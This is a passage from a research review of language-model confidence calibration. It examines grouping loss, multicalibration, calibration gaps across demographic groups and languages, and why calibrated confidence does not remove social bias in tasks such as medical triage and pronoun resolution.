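RLCR clearly beats the constant-confidence baseline only on TriviaQA. On most of the other tests, its overall confidence level is wrong, which hurts its score more than varying confidence between answers helps. CALIBER does better, clearly beating the baseline on two of its three tests, but it does much worse on SimpleQA, where its score is more than four times the baseline's.

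The comparison is harsh, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new task without checking some answers, but it suggests a remedy. An organization that wants to use a model for a new kind of question can check a few hundred answers and fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy, as Wu and colleagues did on SimpleQA. That would correct most of the model's overall over- or underconfidence, and the trained model's better discrimination between right and wrong answers would then be useful. People who ask a chat assistant about whatever comes up have no such curve. They can't tell whether a stated confidence of 60% corresponds to roughly 90% accuracy, as it might on everyday knowledge, or closer to 10%, as it might on obscure facts.

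## Whether calibration holds for different groups of people

Even within one subject, the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy for different groups of people. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on each of 200 medical questions, half about patients from one group and half about patients from another, but answer correctly more often for one group. A test that averages over all the questions will not show this difference.

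| | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80% | 95% | 15 points underconfident |
| Group B | 100 | 80% | 65% | 15 points overconfident |
| Both | 200 | 80% | 80% | none |

The pooled ECE is zero, because 160 of the 200 answers are right. But a doctor who accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 75% would accept all 200 and act on 35 wrong answers about group B and only 5 about group A.

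Subgroup calibration requires stated confidence to match accuracy within each group. A group can be the people a question is about, the people who ask it, or the people whose role a model plays.

### Grouping loss and multicalibration

The harm in the example has a name, *grouping loss*. It is one of three parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

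Calibration loss is the reliability term in Murphy's formula. Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the accuracy of all answers given at the same confidence and each answer's own chance of being right. Irreducible loss is what would remain even if the model stated each answer's own chance. If every answer in the example has a 95% chance of being right for group A and a 65% chance for group B, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.0225 and the irreducible loss is 0.1375, for a total of 0.16. Stating 95% for group A and 65% for group B, instead of 80% for both, would remove the grouping loss.

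Researchers can't observe an individual answer's chance of being right, so they divide the answers into subgroups and use the accuracy of each. This gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because a finer division can reveal more variation. If answers to half the questions about group B were right 90% of the time and answers to the other half 40%, the estimated grouping loss would rise from 0.0225 to 0.054.

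People also belong to several groups at once. In the next example, a model always states 80% confidence, and each of the four inner cells covers the same number of answers.

| Share right | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Spanish speakers | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model can be perfectly calibrated for men, for women, for English speakers and for Spanish speakers, yet be off by 15 points for every combination of gender and language. *Multicalibration* is calibration within each of many groups that may overlap, and it would catch this problem if the groups included the combinations. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) apply it to scores that estimate whether an answer contains a hallucination. They note that no method can guarantee calibration for each individual question,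 so the choice of groups determines how specific the guarantee can be.

### Popular and obscure people

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of grouping loss in language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They took about 10,000 facts of each of three kinds from a public database: people's birth years, founders of businesses and composers of pieces of music. They recorded each person's nationality and measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to the subject of the question.

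The models had no calibration training. One measure of confidence was the model's verbalized confidence in the most probable of its several guesses. The other was SelfCheckGPT, which measures output consistency by sampling several answers and having a second model judge whether they contradict the first answer.

Mistral 7B's confidence in people's birth years, measured with SelfCheckGPT, was close to its accuracy overall. It was also well calibrated for Americans and French people, but poorly calibrated for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The models were generally more overconfident about obscure people than about popular ones.

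Chen and colleagues then compared two corrections. Standard calibration fits a single curve from confidence to accuracy. Their own method, *reconfidencing*, fits a separate curve for each of eight groups of questions. A decision tree groups questions on which the model is overconfident or underconfident to a similar degree. The tree uses the model's internal representation of each question, not nationality or popularity.

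| Model and measure | Brier: before | One curve | Curve per group | Grouping loss: before | One curve | Curve per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, sampled answers | 24.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 7B, sampled answers | 58.7 | 33.9 | 27.1 | 4.67 | 8.83 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, verbalized | 128.5 | 34.1 | 26.6 | 9.55 | 9.13 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA 7B, verbalized | 86.8 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.36 |

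The figures are in hundredths, and one of the Brier scores is above 100, the maximum under the usual definition. The researchers probably added the squared errors for "right" and "wrong", which would double every value. On this scale, the example of groups A and B has a grouping loss of 4.5.

The first row shows how standard calibration can improve the average while the groups drift apart. The Brier score fell from 24.2 to 20.3, but the grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. A single curve changes the number attached to each level of confidence and leaves the same answers together, so it can't reduce the true grouping loss. It can increase it by giving two levels the same number, which puts more varied answers under one label. (The small fall in the third row must therefore come from the way the researchers estimated the loss.)

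After standard calibration, Mistral's verbalized confidence had a grouping loss of 9.13, which means the corrected confidence typically differed from a subgroup's accuracy by at least 21 percentage points. Before correction, this problem was small compared with the model's general overconfidence, which accounted for most of the Brier score. It became visible once the average was right, which is what calibration training aims for.

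Reconfidencing lowered both measures in every row and brought the curves for different nationalities closer to perfect calibration. The zero in the first row means only that the researchers found no remaining differences using their subgroups. Grouping loss is an average, so it can be low even when calibration is poor for a small group. It was only 0.21 for Mistral's answers about birth years, despite poor calibration for Indian and Chinese people. A group that makes up 1% of the questions and is off by 30 points adds only 0.18 to the loss.

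### One added sentence about a patient

More has been written about people of some nationalities than others, so a model's accuracy will differ between them too. A stricter test changes only a person's group. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, did this with 2,364 four-option medical exam questions from MedQA, each describing an adult patient. Before the final question, they added one sentence giving the patient's sexual orientation (heterosexual or homosexual), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both. They left out psychiatric questions and any that already mentioned orientation or religion, to keep the added sentence from affecting the diagnosis.

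They tested nine models without adding calibration training. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed confidence from semantic entropy, rather than asking for verbalized confidence. With four fixed options, this score measures how consistent the answers are, not the chance of being right. For example, if nine of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 77%.

The table gives the change from the original question for four of the models. Changes in accuracy, confidence and ECE are in percentage points.

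| Model (accuracy on original questions) | Added word | Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (84.3%) | heterosexual | −1.7 | −1.0 | +13.6% | +1.1 |
| | homosexual | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29.3% | +1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (77.4%) | heterosexual | −2.7 | −2.0 | +13.5% | +0.3 |
| | homosexual | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32.0% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (78.4%) | heterosexual | −1.4 | +0.1 | +9.0% | +1.0 |
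| | homosexual | −3.1 | −0.1 | +10.8% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (89.2%) | heterosexual | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6% | −0.3 |
| | homosexual | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6.0% | 0.0 |

The "heterosexual" sentence is the control. It accounts for almost half of the rise in Llama's Brier score and most of the rise in GPT-4.1-mini's, although Testoni and Calixto describe its effect as nearly neutral. Any irrelevant sentence about sexual orientation seems to distract these models somewhat. The effect specific to "homosexual" is the difference between the two rows. For accuracy, that difference is 4.6 points for OpenBioLLM, a model adapted to medicine, and between 0.5 and 1.7 points for the other three.

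The Brier score also mixes accuracy with calibration. When an answer at confidence c changes from right to wrong, its penalty rises from (1 − c)² to c², a difference of 2c − 1. Llama's average confidence was about 86%, so each new error would add about 0.72. With 2.9% more answers wrong, the Brier score would rise by about 0.021, and the actual rise was about 0.023. New errors alone could therefore explain nearly all of it. (The estimate is rough, because the researchers computed accuracy from one sampled answer and the Brier score from the majority of ten.)

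The ECE measures calibration better, and it changed only modestly. Llama's rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points, and GPT-5.1's barely changed. The paper's term "calibration crisis" is too strong. In three of the four models, average confidence fell roughly in line with accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini is the worrying exception. Its accuracy fell three points while its confidence stayed at about 91%, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught the additional errors.

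The effect persisted when the questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when "homosexual" was added and by 0.6 points when "heterosexual" was added. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure caused by cirrhosis of the liver, from the original text. When the word "homosexual" was added, it instead answered HIV-associated nephropathy, a kidney disease caused by HIV. Its confidence remained high, although nothing in the description supported this diagnosis.

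OpenBioLLM lost 7.2 points of accuracy when the patient's identity was in a separate sentence, but 3.5 points when it was in the opening description of the patient. The evidence that combined identities do additional harm is weaker than the paper suggests. Adding a religion to "homosexual" lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate changes in only 8 of the 27 pairings of model and religion. For OpenBioLLM, every combination reduced accuracy less than "homosexual" alone. The tests did not include models that reason at length, and GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning.

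### Gender

*The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) tested six open models on sentences in which either "he" or "she" could be used, such as one about a lawyer who won a case. It measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the pronouns. Since neither pronoun is the true answer, it counted a prediction as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered stereotypical. A model would therefore be perfectly calibrated if its confidence matched how often it agreed with the annotators' stereotypes.

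They also proposed a measure called *Gender-ECE*. It divides the sentences by the pronoun the model prefers, computes the ECE for each half and takes the average:

Gender-ECE = ½ (ECE for "he" + ECE for "she").

Here are the results for five of the models on one set of sentences.

| Model | ECE | ECE for "he" | ECE for "she" | Gender-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
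| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.217 | 0.149 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.267 |

Gender-ECE averages a model's calibration errors for "he" and "she", so it can hide the difference it was designed to find. Llama and Qwen have almost the same Gender-ECE, but Llama's two errors are equal, while Qwen's error is three times as large for "she" as for "he". Gemma's error is larger for "he". Reporting the two errors separately is therefore more informative.

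Sabir and colleagues report a much larger gap when they divide the sentences by the annotators' choice instead. On another set of sentences, Gemma's ECE was 0.07 where the annotators chose the male pronoun and 0.90 where they chose the female one. This is not evidence of poor subgroup calibration, because dividing answers by the outcome makes any uncertain model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives "he" an 80% probability in 100 sentences, and the annotators chose "he" in 80 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is 20 points too low on the 80 sentences labelled "he", where it is always right, and 80 points too high on the 20 labelled "she", where it is always wrong. Groups therefore have to be defined by something other than the right answer. The figures do show that Gemma preferred the male pronoun almost everywhere.

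For verbalized confidence, the closest evidence comes from the role-playing experiments of Xu and colleagues. Each model saw ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, then answered them separately. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave estimates below their actual scores in every demographic role, and the shortfall was larger when they played a woman than a man. They were also more underconfident when playing people aged 18–24 or over 55 than when playing people between those ages. Accuracy changed little between roles, and GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same in all of them. The paper's findings on race are inconsistent, since it describes the Asian role as more confident than others in one place and as underconfident in another.

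These experiments show that a demographic label can change the confidence a model states without a matching change in accuracy. The model was playing the role of a woman, so the experiments did not measure how well calibrated it is when a woman asks it a question.

### Languages

Calibration clearly differs by language, which is one way to group the people asking the questions. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that human translators had put into other languages. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose. This table compares English with the average of 14 other languages for six of the families.

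| Model | ECE: English | Other languages | AUROC: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

In languages other than English, all eight model families were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and all but Olmo3 had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). The gap between English and other languages was smallest for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. On a second test with 122 languages, LLaMA3 tended to do better in languages with more text on the web.

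Some of the errors are overconfidence and others are underconfidence. Aya was overconfident in every language, while Zhou and colleagues describe LLaMA3 as well calibrated in English and underconfident elsewhere. But at least some of LLaMA3's error in Chinese must be overconfidence, because it was right only 23% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.23 of its ECE of 0.42. Lowering or raising confidence by the same amount in all languages would therefore help some speakers and harm others.

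Evidence on confidence stated in words or numbers is thinner and also mixed. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), answers that GPT-4o gave with strong expressions of certainty were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Lower accuracy in Mandarin may explain some of the difference, but readers who trust the model's wording would still be misled more often in Mandarin. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and stated their confidence. Llama 70B was right more often on French texts from a children's encyclopedia than on English ones (94.7% against 88.7%), but it stated higher confidence on the English texts.

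Further training in one language can also affect confidence in another. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made models overconfident in languages with little training text. This happened even when the tuning data contained none of those languages, and accuracy in them did not improve. Calibration training is a different kind of fine-tuning, but its usual question sets, such as HotpotQA and TriviaQA, are in English, so good results on them may not hold for questions in other languages, such as Swahili.

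### The missing direct test

None of these studies measured calibration across demographic groups in a model that had been through calibration training, and no other published study appears to have done so. The existing evidence shows that group differences exist in models without this training and that a single correction curve does not eliminate them. It is not known whether a method such as RLCR would.

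A reward based on the Brier score may reduce calibration gaps between groups. The score includes grouping loss, so a model gets a higher reward for stating different confidence levels for groups with different accuracy, provided it can tell the groups apart. In the first example, stating 95% for group A and 65% for group B instead of 80% for both would raise the average RLCR reward by 0.0225. Training only for a low pooled ECE would not reward this change.

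However, the incentive is weaker for smaller groups. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence, which matches its accuracy except for a group that makes up 1% of the training questions, where its accuracy is 65%. Lowering the stated confidence for that group to 65% would raise the average reward by only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. If the group doesn't appear in training at all, the reward doesn't depend on what confidence the model states for it.

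If a trained model's stated confidence follows output consistency on unfamiliar questions, as the probes of Yax and colleagues did, it will miss errors like those GPT-4.1-mini made in the medical test, where accuracy fell but consistency did not.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving the medical questions, with each added sentence, to one model before and after calibration training and asking it to state its confidence. They could then compare the gap between confidence and accuracy for each sentence to see whether training had narrowed the differences or only lowered confidence overall. Repeating the test in several languages would cover differences between the people asking.

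### Correcting confidence group by group

The most direct remedy is a separate correction for each group, which requires somebody to identify the groups. Language is the easiest case because a system can usually recognize it from the question. Zhou and colleagues found that for most languages other than English, layers shortly before the final one gave better calibrated probabilities than the final layer itself. Their method, LACE, chooses the best layers for each language, averages their probabilities and fits a separate correction. It needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a paid service could not apply it. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration examples in several languages partly reduced the errors outside English. Another option is to translate the question first. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*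 (2026) reports that a system using the same confidence threshold for every language accepts a very different share of its answers in each, and that translation reduces these differences.

Other groups are harder to identify. A question may give no sign of the user's age, and a patient's sexual orientation may be missing from the notes or only implied. Testoni and Calixto point out that deleting such details is not a reliable solution either, because the details are sometimes medically relevant.

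Reconfidencing discovers groups instead of relying on named ones. But the groups it finds are sets of questions with similar errors, which may not match any group of people. With only eight sets, a small minority can easily end up in a larger set whose average looks fine. The method also showed no advantage on open-ended questions, such as those in TruthfulQA.

A multicalibration procedure can handle a long list of overlapping groups. It typically finds a group and a level of confidence with a large gap between confidence and accuracy, adjusts the confidence of those answers, and repeats until no group on the list has a large gap. But it needs enough checked answers in each group. The categories Xu and colleagues used, three genders, four races and four age bands, make 48 combinations. A thousand checked answers would leave an average of about 21 for each. At 80% accuracy, the standard error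 for 21 answers is about 9 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points would be indistinguishable from random variation.

Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. If five answers are given at 80% confidence and each has an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will still differ from 80% by 13 points on average, and this difference adds to the ECE. Sabir and colleagues measured this effect by drawing random samples from a set of 771 sentences. For one model, the ECE averaged 0.263 (standard deviation 0.038) in samples of 50 and 0.240 (standard deviation 0.008) in samples of 500. A minority group can therefore have a higher ECE than the majority because the test contains fewer of its members. Comparing equal numbers of answers from each group removes this distortion, but the estimates are still noisy.

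Adding a sentence stating the patient's identity to an existing question, as in the medical study, is an easier way to look for problems. Each question can be compared with and without the sentence, so all 2,364 questions can be used to estimate the effect of every identity, however rare it is among real patients. The method detects only the effects of what the added sentence mentions, so it would miss poorer calibration for people whose group shows in how they write.

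## Why calibrated confidence does not remove social bias

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy for both women and men while its answers still treat them differently. Subgroup calibration measures only how well confidence matches accuracy within each group, so it can miss social bias in the answers themselves. The usual test for social bias is to change only a person's group and see whether the answer changes.

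Calibration training can leave biased answers in place for three reasons. The confidence penalty applies to the model's stated confidence, not to its choice of answer. If the labels that define a right answer are biased, a model that is well calibrated to them reproduces the bias. And confidence can be equally well calibrated for two groups even when their error rates are very different.

### The penalty applies to the number

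Suppose a model reads short texts about a doctor and a nurse, exactly one of whom is a woman, and must say which one. The texts contain no evidence, but in the answer key the woman is the nurse 70% of the time. Before calibration training, the model always answers "the nurse" and states 95% confidence. After training, it gives the same answers but states 70% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated.

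Under the RLCR reward, the average Brier penalty for an answer with honest confidence is p(1 − p), where p is the answer's chance of being right. The penalty is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both "the nurse" at 70% and "the doctor" at 30%, so the two answers differ only in their reward for being right. That reward averages 0.7 for "the nurse" and 0.3 for "the doctor". Since this holds for every text, training pushes the model to give the stereotyped answer every time, and the model misidentifies every female doctor.

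A developer could instead mark "the text doesn't say" as the right answer. Training with a confidence penalty would then favour that answer, but so would ordinary reinforcement learning with the same labels, so the improvement would come from the labels rather than the penalty.

### Biased labels

Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches the labels, so it does not correct bias in the labels themselves. Suppose triage nurses rate 80% of men with certain symptoms as urgent, but only 60% of women with the same symptoms. A model trained to predict these ratings gets the lowest expected Brier score by giving "urgent" a probability of 80% for men and 60% for women. It is then perfectly calibrated for both groups but reproduces the nurses' bias. Testing calibration separately for men and women would not reveal this bias if the test used the same ratings as labels.

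*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a widely used healthcare algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness.

Sabir and colleagues ran a small experiment with biased labels, using a pronoun test that counts a prediction as "right" when it matches the annotators' stereotype. They corrected the pronoun probabilities with a curve fitted on 385 sentences and tested on 386 others. The calibration error fell to about a third of its earlier value. Agreement with the stereotypes rose in all five models for which they give figures, for example from 61.1% to 76.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.8% to 74.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Such a correction can change which pronoun a model prefers because it can move the probability of "he" across 50%.

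Gemma-2-9B is a partial exception. Before the correction, it favoured "he" almost everywhere with high confidence. The correction moved its probabilities close to 50%, while its agreement with the stereotypes rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. Calibration weakened the model's general preference for men because that preference matched the annotators' labels poorly. Sabir and colleagues rightly warn that such corrections are not a way of mitigating bias.

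### Equal calibration with unequal errors

Even with unbiased labels, equal calibration doesn't ensure equal rates of error. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied this problem in instruments that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The central relation follows from the definitions of four quantities for a group of N people:

- b is the *base rate*, the share of the group who reoffend.
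- v is the share of positive predictions ("will reoffend") that are correct.
- m is the share of reoffenders whom the instrument misses.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of people who don't reoffend but receive a positive prediction.

The group contains bN reoffenders, and the instrument correctly identifies bN(1 − m) of them. For every v correct positive predictions there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the number of wrong ones is bN(1 − m)(1 − v)/v. Dividing this by the (1 − b)N people who don't reoffend gives

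false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the instrument's positive predictions are correct, and it misses 20% of reoffenders. The false-positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
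| Correct positive predictions | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A language model that made these predictions could be perfectly calibrated by stating 80% confidence for every positive prediction in either group. For negative predictions, it would state 80% in group A, where 400 of 500 are right, and 95% in group B, where 760 of 800 are right. The expected calibration error would be zero in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend would be four times as likely to receive a positive prediction in group A as in group B.

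The relation implies that two groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same share of missed cases if their base rates differ, positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups, and some but not all of those predictions are correct. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or every positive prediction is correct.

The result still allows a calibrated model to have equal error rates in both groups. Suppose the model had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 20% of reoffenders in both groups. In group B, it would make 160 correct positive predictions and 160 wrong ones. It could still be calibrated by stating 50% confidence for these and 80% for the positive predictions in group A. But its positive predictions could not be equally reliable for both groups. A gap in false-positive rates also does not prove prejudice, since the gap in the table comes entirely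 from the base rates. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the base rates differ and on what happens to people who receive a wrong prediction.

### Emergency triage with the patient's gender changed

The relation compares groups of different people, whose base rates can differ. A test that changes only the gender in a patient's description removes that difference, because both versions describe the same patient. Young and Matthews ran such a test on five language models without adding calibration training.

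The study used 9,346 pairs of case descriptions built from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two versions of a case had the same age, complaint, vital signs and medications, but one described a woman and the other a man, each with an invented first name. The models assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). This level is the model's answer, not a statement of confidence, so the study is relevant to calibration only in a broader sense.

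Two of its measures matter here. The *female-to-male ratio* uses only the pairs in which the two versions received different levels. It is the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level divided by the number in which the man did, so 1 means that neither gender received the less urgent level more often. The *calibration gap* compares outcomes for women and men whom the model placed at the same level. Young and Matthews computed the share of each gender at each level who were admitted, were transferred or died, and the gap is the largest difference between the genders at any level.

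| Model | Pairs with different levels | Female-to-male ratio | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 0.013 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.026 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.020 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest directional effect and tied with Gemini-3-Flash for the lowest calibration gap. It gave the man and the woman different urgency levels in roughly 1,120 pairs. The woman received the less urgent level in about 765 of these and the man in about 355. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. Yet at level 3, for example, 43% of both the women and the men went on to have one of the serious outcomes. The model would have passed an audit that checked only whether women and men at the same level had serious outcomes at the same rate.

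The two results are compatible because the calibration gap is an average over everyone at a given confidence level. The excess of pairs that disadvantaged the woman is about 4% of all pairs, too few to change the average much, but the difference could matter a great deal to the women affected.

The study's design may also partly explain the low gap. Young and Matthews link each case description to the outcome of the original visit, but do not say whether they also do this for the gender-swapped versions. If they do, each patient appears once as a woman and once as a man with the same outcome, so the gap is bound to be small.

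The share of pairs with different levels is weaker evidence of bias than the ratio. Young and Matthews also tested DeepSeek with the name, age and gender removed, which should have made the two versions identical. It still gave different levels in 11.9% of pairs, so much of its inconsistency is probably random variation between runs. But the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, which suggests that the direction of the differences came from the patient's identity. Removing this information also reduced DeepSeek's agreement with the levels hospital staff had assigned, perhaps because age is medically relevant. Telling DeepSeek to ignore demographics lowered the ratio only to 2.12.

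Young and Matthews describe the contrast as similar in style to Chouldechova's result, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not cover swapped pairs. Their finding is empirical and concerns particular models.

### Questions with no agreed answer

A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. When a question has no right answer, that share is undefined, so calibration training has no target.

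Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, tested ten open models on ambiguous sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" could be either person. They argue that a fair model should be equally unsure of both people, and they measured uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to the two occupations. On their own set of 14,132 ambiguous sentences, Mistral-7B was the most certain, with an average uncertainty equal to that of a 94–6 split. Even the least certain model, Pythia-1B, had an average uncertainty equal to that of a 77–23 split.

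They also proposed a fairness score, UCerF. For ambiguous sentences, it is

1 − ½ |certainty with "he" − certainty with "she"|,

where certainty is 0 for an even split and 1 when one occupation has all the probability. The formula has a serious gap. Suppose a model gives "developer" 90% when the pronoun is "he" and "designer" 90% when it is "she". Its answer depends entirely on gender, but its certainty is the same in both cases, so it gets a perfect score. Equal confidence is no more a guarantee of equal treatment here than it is in triage.

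Some requests do not ask for a fact. In *B-score*, for example, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a sentence about a mathematician, "male or female". On questions that called for a preference or a free choice, GPT-4o gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average. If a model writes about a male mathematician nearly every time, attaching a confidence figure to the sentence would not correct the imbalance.

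Developers can use the share of annotators who prefer each answer as the confidence target. A calibrated model would then report how common an opinion is among the annotators, so its confidence would reflect any prejudice they share.

### Low confidence as a warning

Calibration can be useful even when it doesn't change an answer. If a model states low confidence in its stereotyped guesses, a system can send them to a person for review. This works best when the text gives no evidence and the stereotype doesn't predict the truth. A calibrated model choosing between two people should then state about 50% confidence in either one, so a rule that flags every answer below 70% would send all of these guesses to review.

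Reviewing only low-confidence answers fails when the stereotype predicts the label. If the nurse is the woman in 90% of cases, a calibrated model gives that answer 90% confidence, and it passes without review. Such review therefore catches statistically weak stereotypes but misses those that are usually true and unfair to the exceptions.

Social-bias benchmarks offer some support for the reply. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian benchmark, found that models were more uncertain when the context left the answer open than when it settled it. Vo and colleagues tested verbalized confidence more directly, using only the ambiguous questions from BBQ, an English benchmark. In these questions, the context does not reveal which of two people fits a description. They removed the option "unknown" and asked four models each question 30 times in separate conversations. The models gave their more frequent answer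 94% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 0.63 for both that answer and the other one.

Vo and colleagues conclude that verbalized confidence is a poor indicator of bias, which is true of the answers. For the questions, the picture is better. A confidence of 0.63 is far below the 0.99 that GPT-4o stated on easy factual questions, so a threshold of 70% would have flagged many of the ambiguous questions. It would have missed many from Command R, whose confidence averaged 0.75. (In this experiment, "bias" means choosing one option too often, whether or not that option is the stereotyped one.)

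Showing a model its earlier answers to the same question changed its answers more, reducing the share of the favourite option from 94% to 77%.

A model could also look for stereotypes and hand off the cases it is unsure about. Arronte Alvarez and Xie Fincham (2026) provide evidence on this approach in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*. They generated 1,727 conversations between a language student and a tutor, each with one remark that expressed a stereotype, contradicted one or was neutral. Three models classified the conversations and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

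| Model | Right | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.9% | 93.4 | 91.2 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for finding the models' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recognize 44% of the stereotypes, and it stated a confidence below 70% for only 4% of its errors. When asked to reconsider, the models changed 0.1% of their answers. The task was to detect bias in a conversation, so the results don't show how often the models give biased answers themselves.

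None of the models in these tests had received additional calibration training. Such training would probably lower their stated confidence, as it does on factual questions, so a confidence threshold would flag more cases. But the threshold would single out stereotyped answers only if the model were less confident in them than in its other answers, and lowering average confidence doesn't ensure that.

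### The missing before-and-after test

No published study seems to have measured the social bias in a model's answers before and after calibration training. Sabir and colleagues came closest, but their correction adjusted pronoun probabilities without changing the models themselves. The view that social bias survives calibration training therefore rests on the argument about rewards and labels, and on indirect evidence from models without that training.

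The confidence penalty gives a model no incentive to choose a fairer answer, but training with it could still affect social bias as a side effect. Many of the HotpotQA questions used for RLCR lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model trained on them might more often detect that a text doesn't identify the nurse, and decline to guess. It might just as well learn to make the most likely guess every time, because a correct guess still earns a reward.

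An experiment could test this by giving the same ambiguous questions, with "unknown" among the options, to three versions of one model: the original, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and one trained with RLCR on the same training questions. Researchers would count the stereotyped answers and record the confidence stated in each. If the two trained versions gave the same number of stereotyped answers but the RLCR version stated lower confidence in them, the calibration reward would have changed the stated confidence but not the bias. Pairs of questions that differ only in a person's social group would extend the test to cases like triage, where "unknown" is not an acceptable answer.
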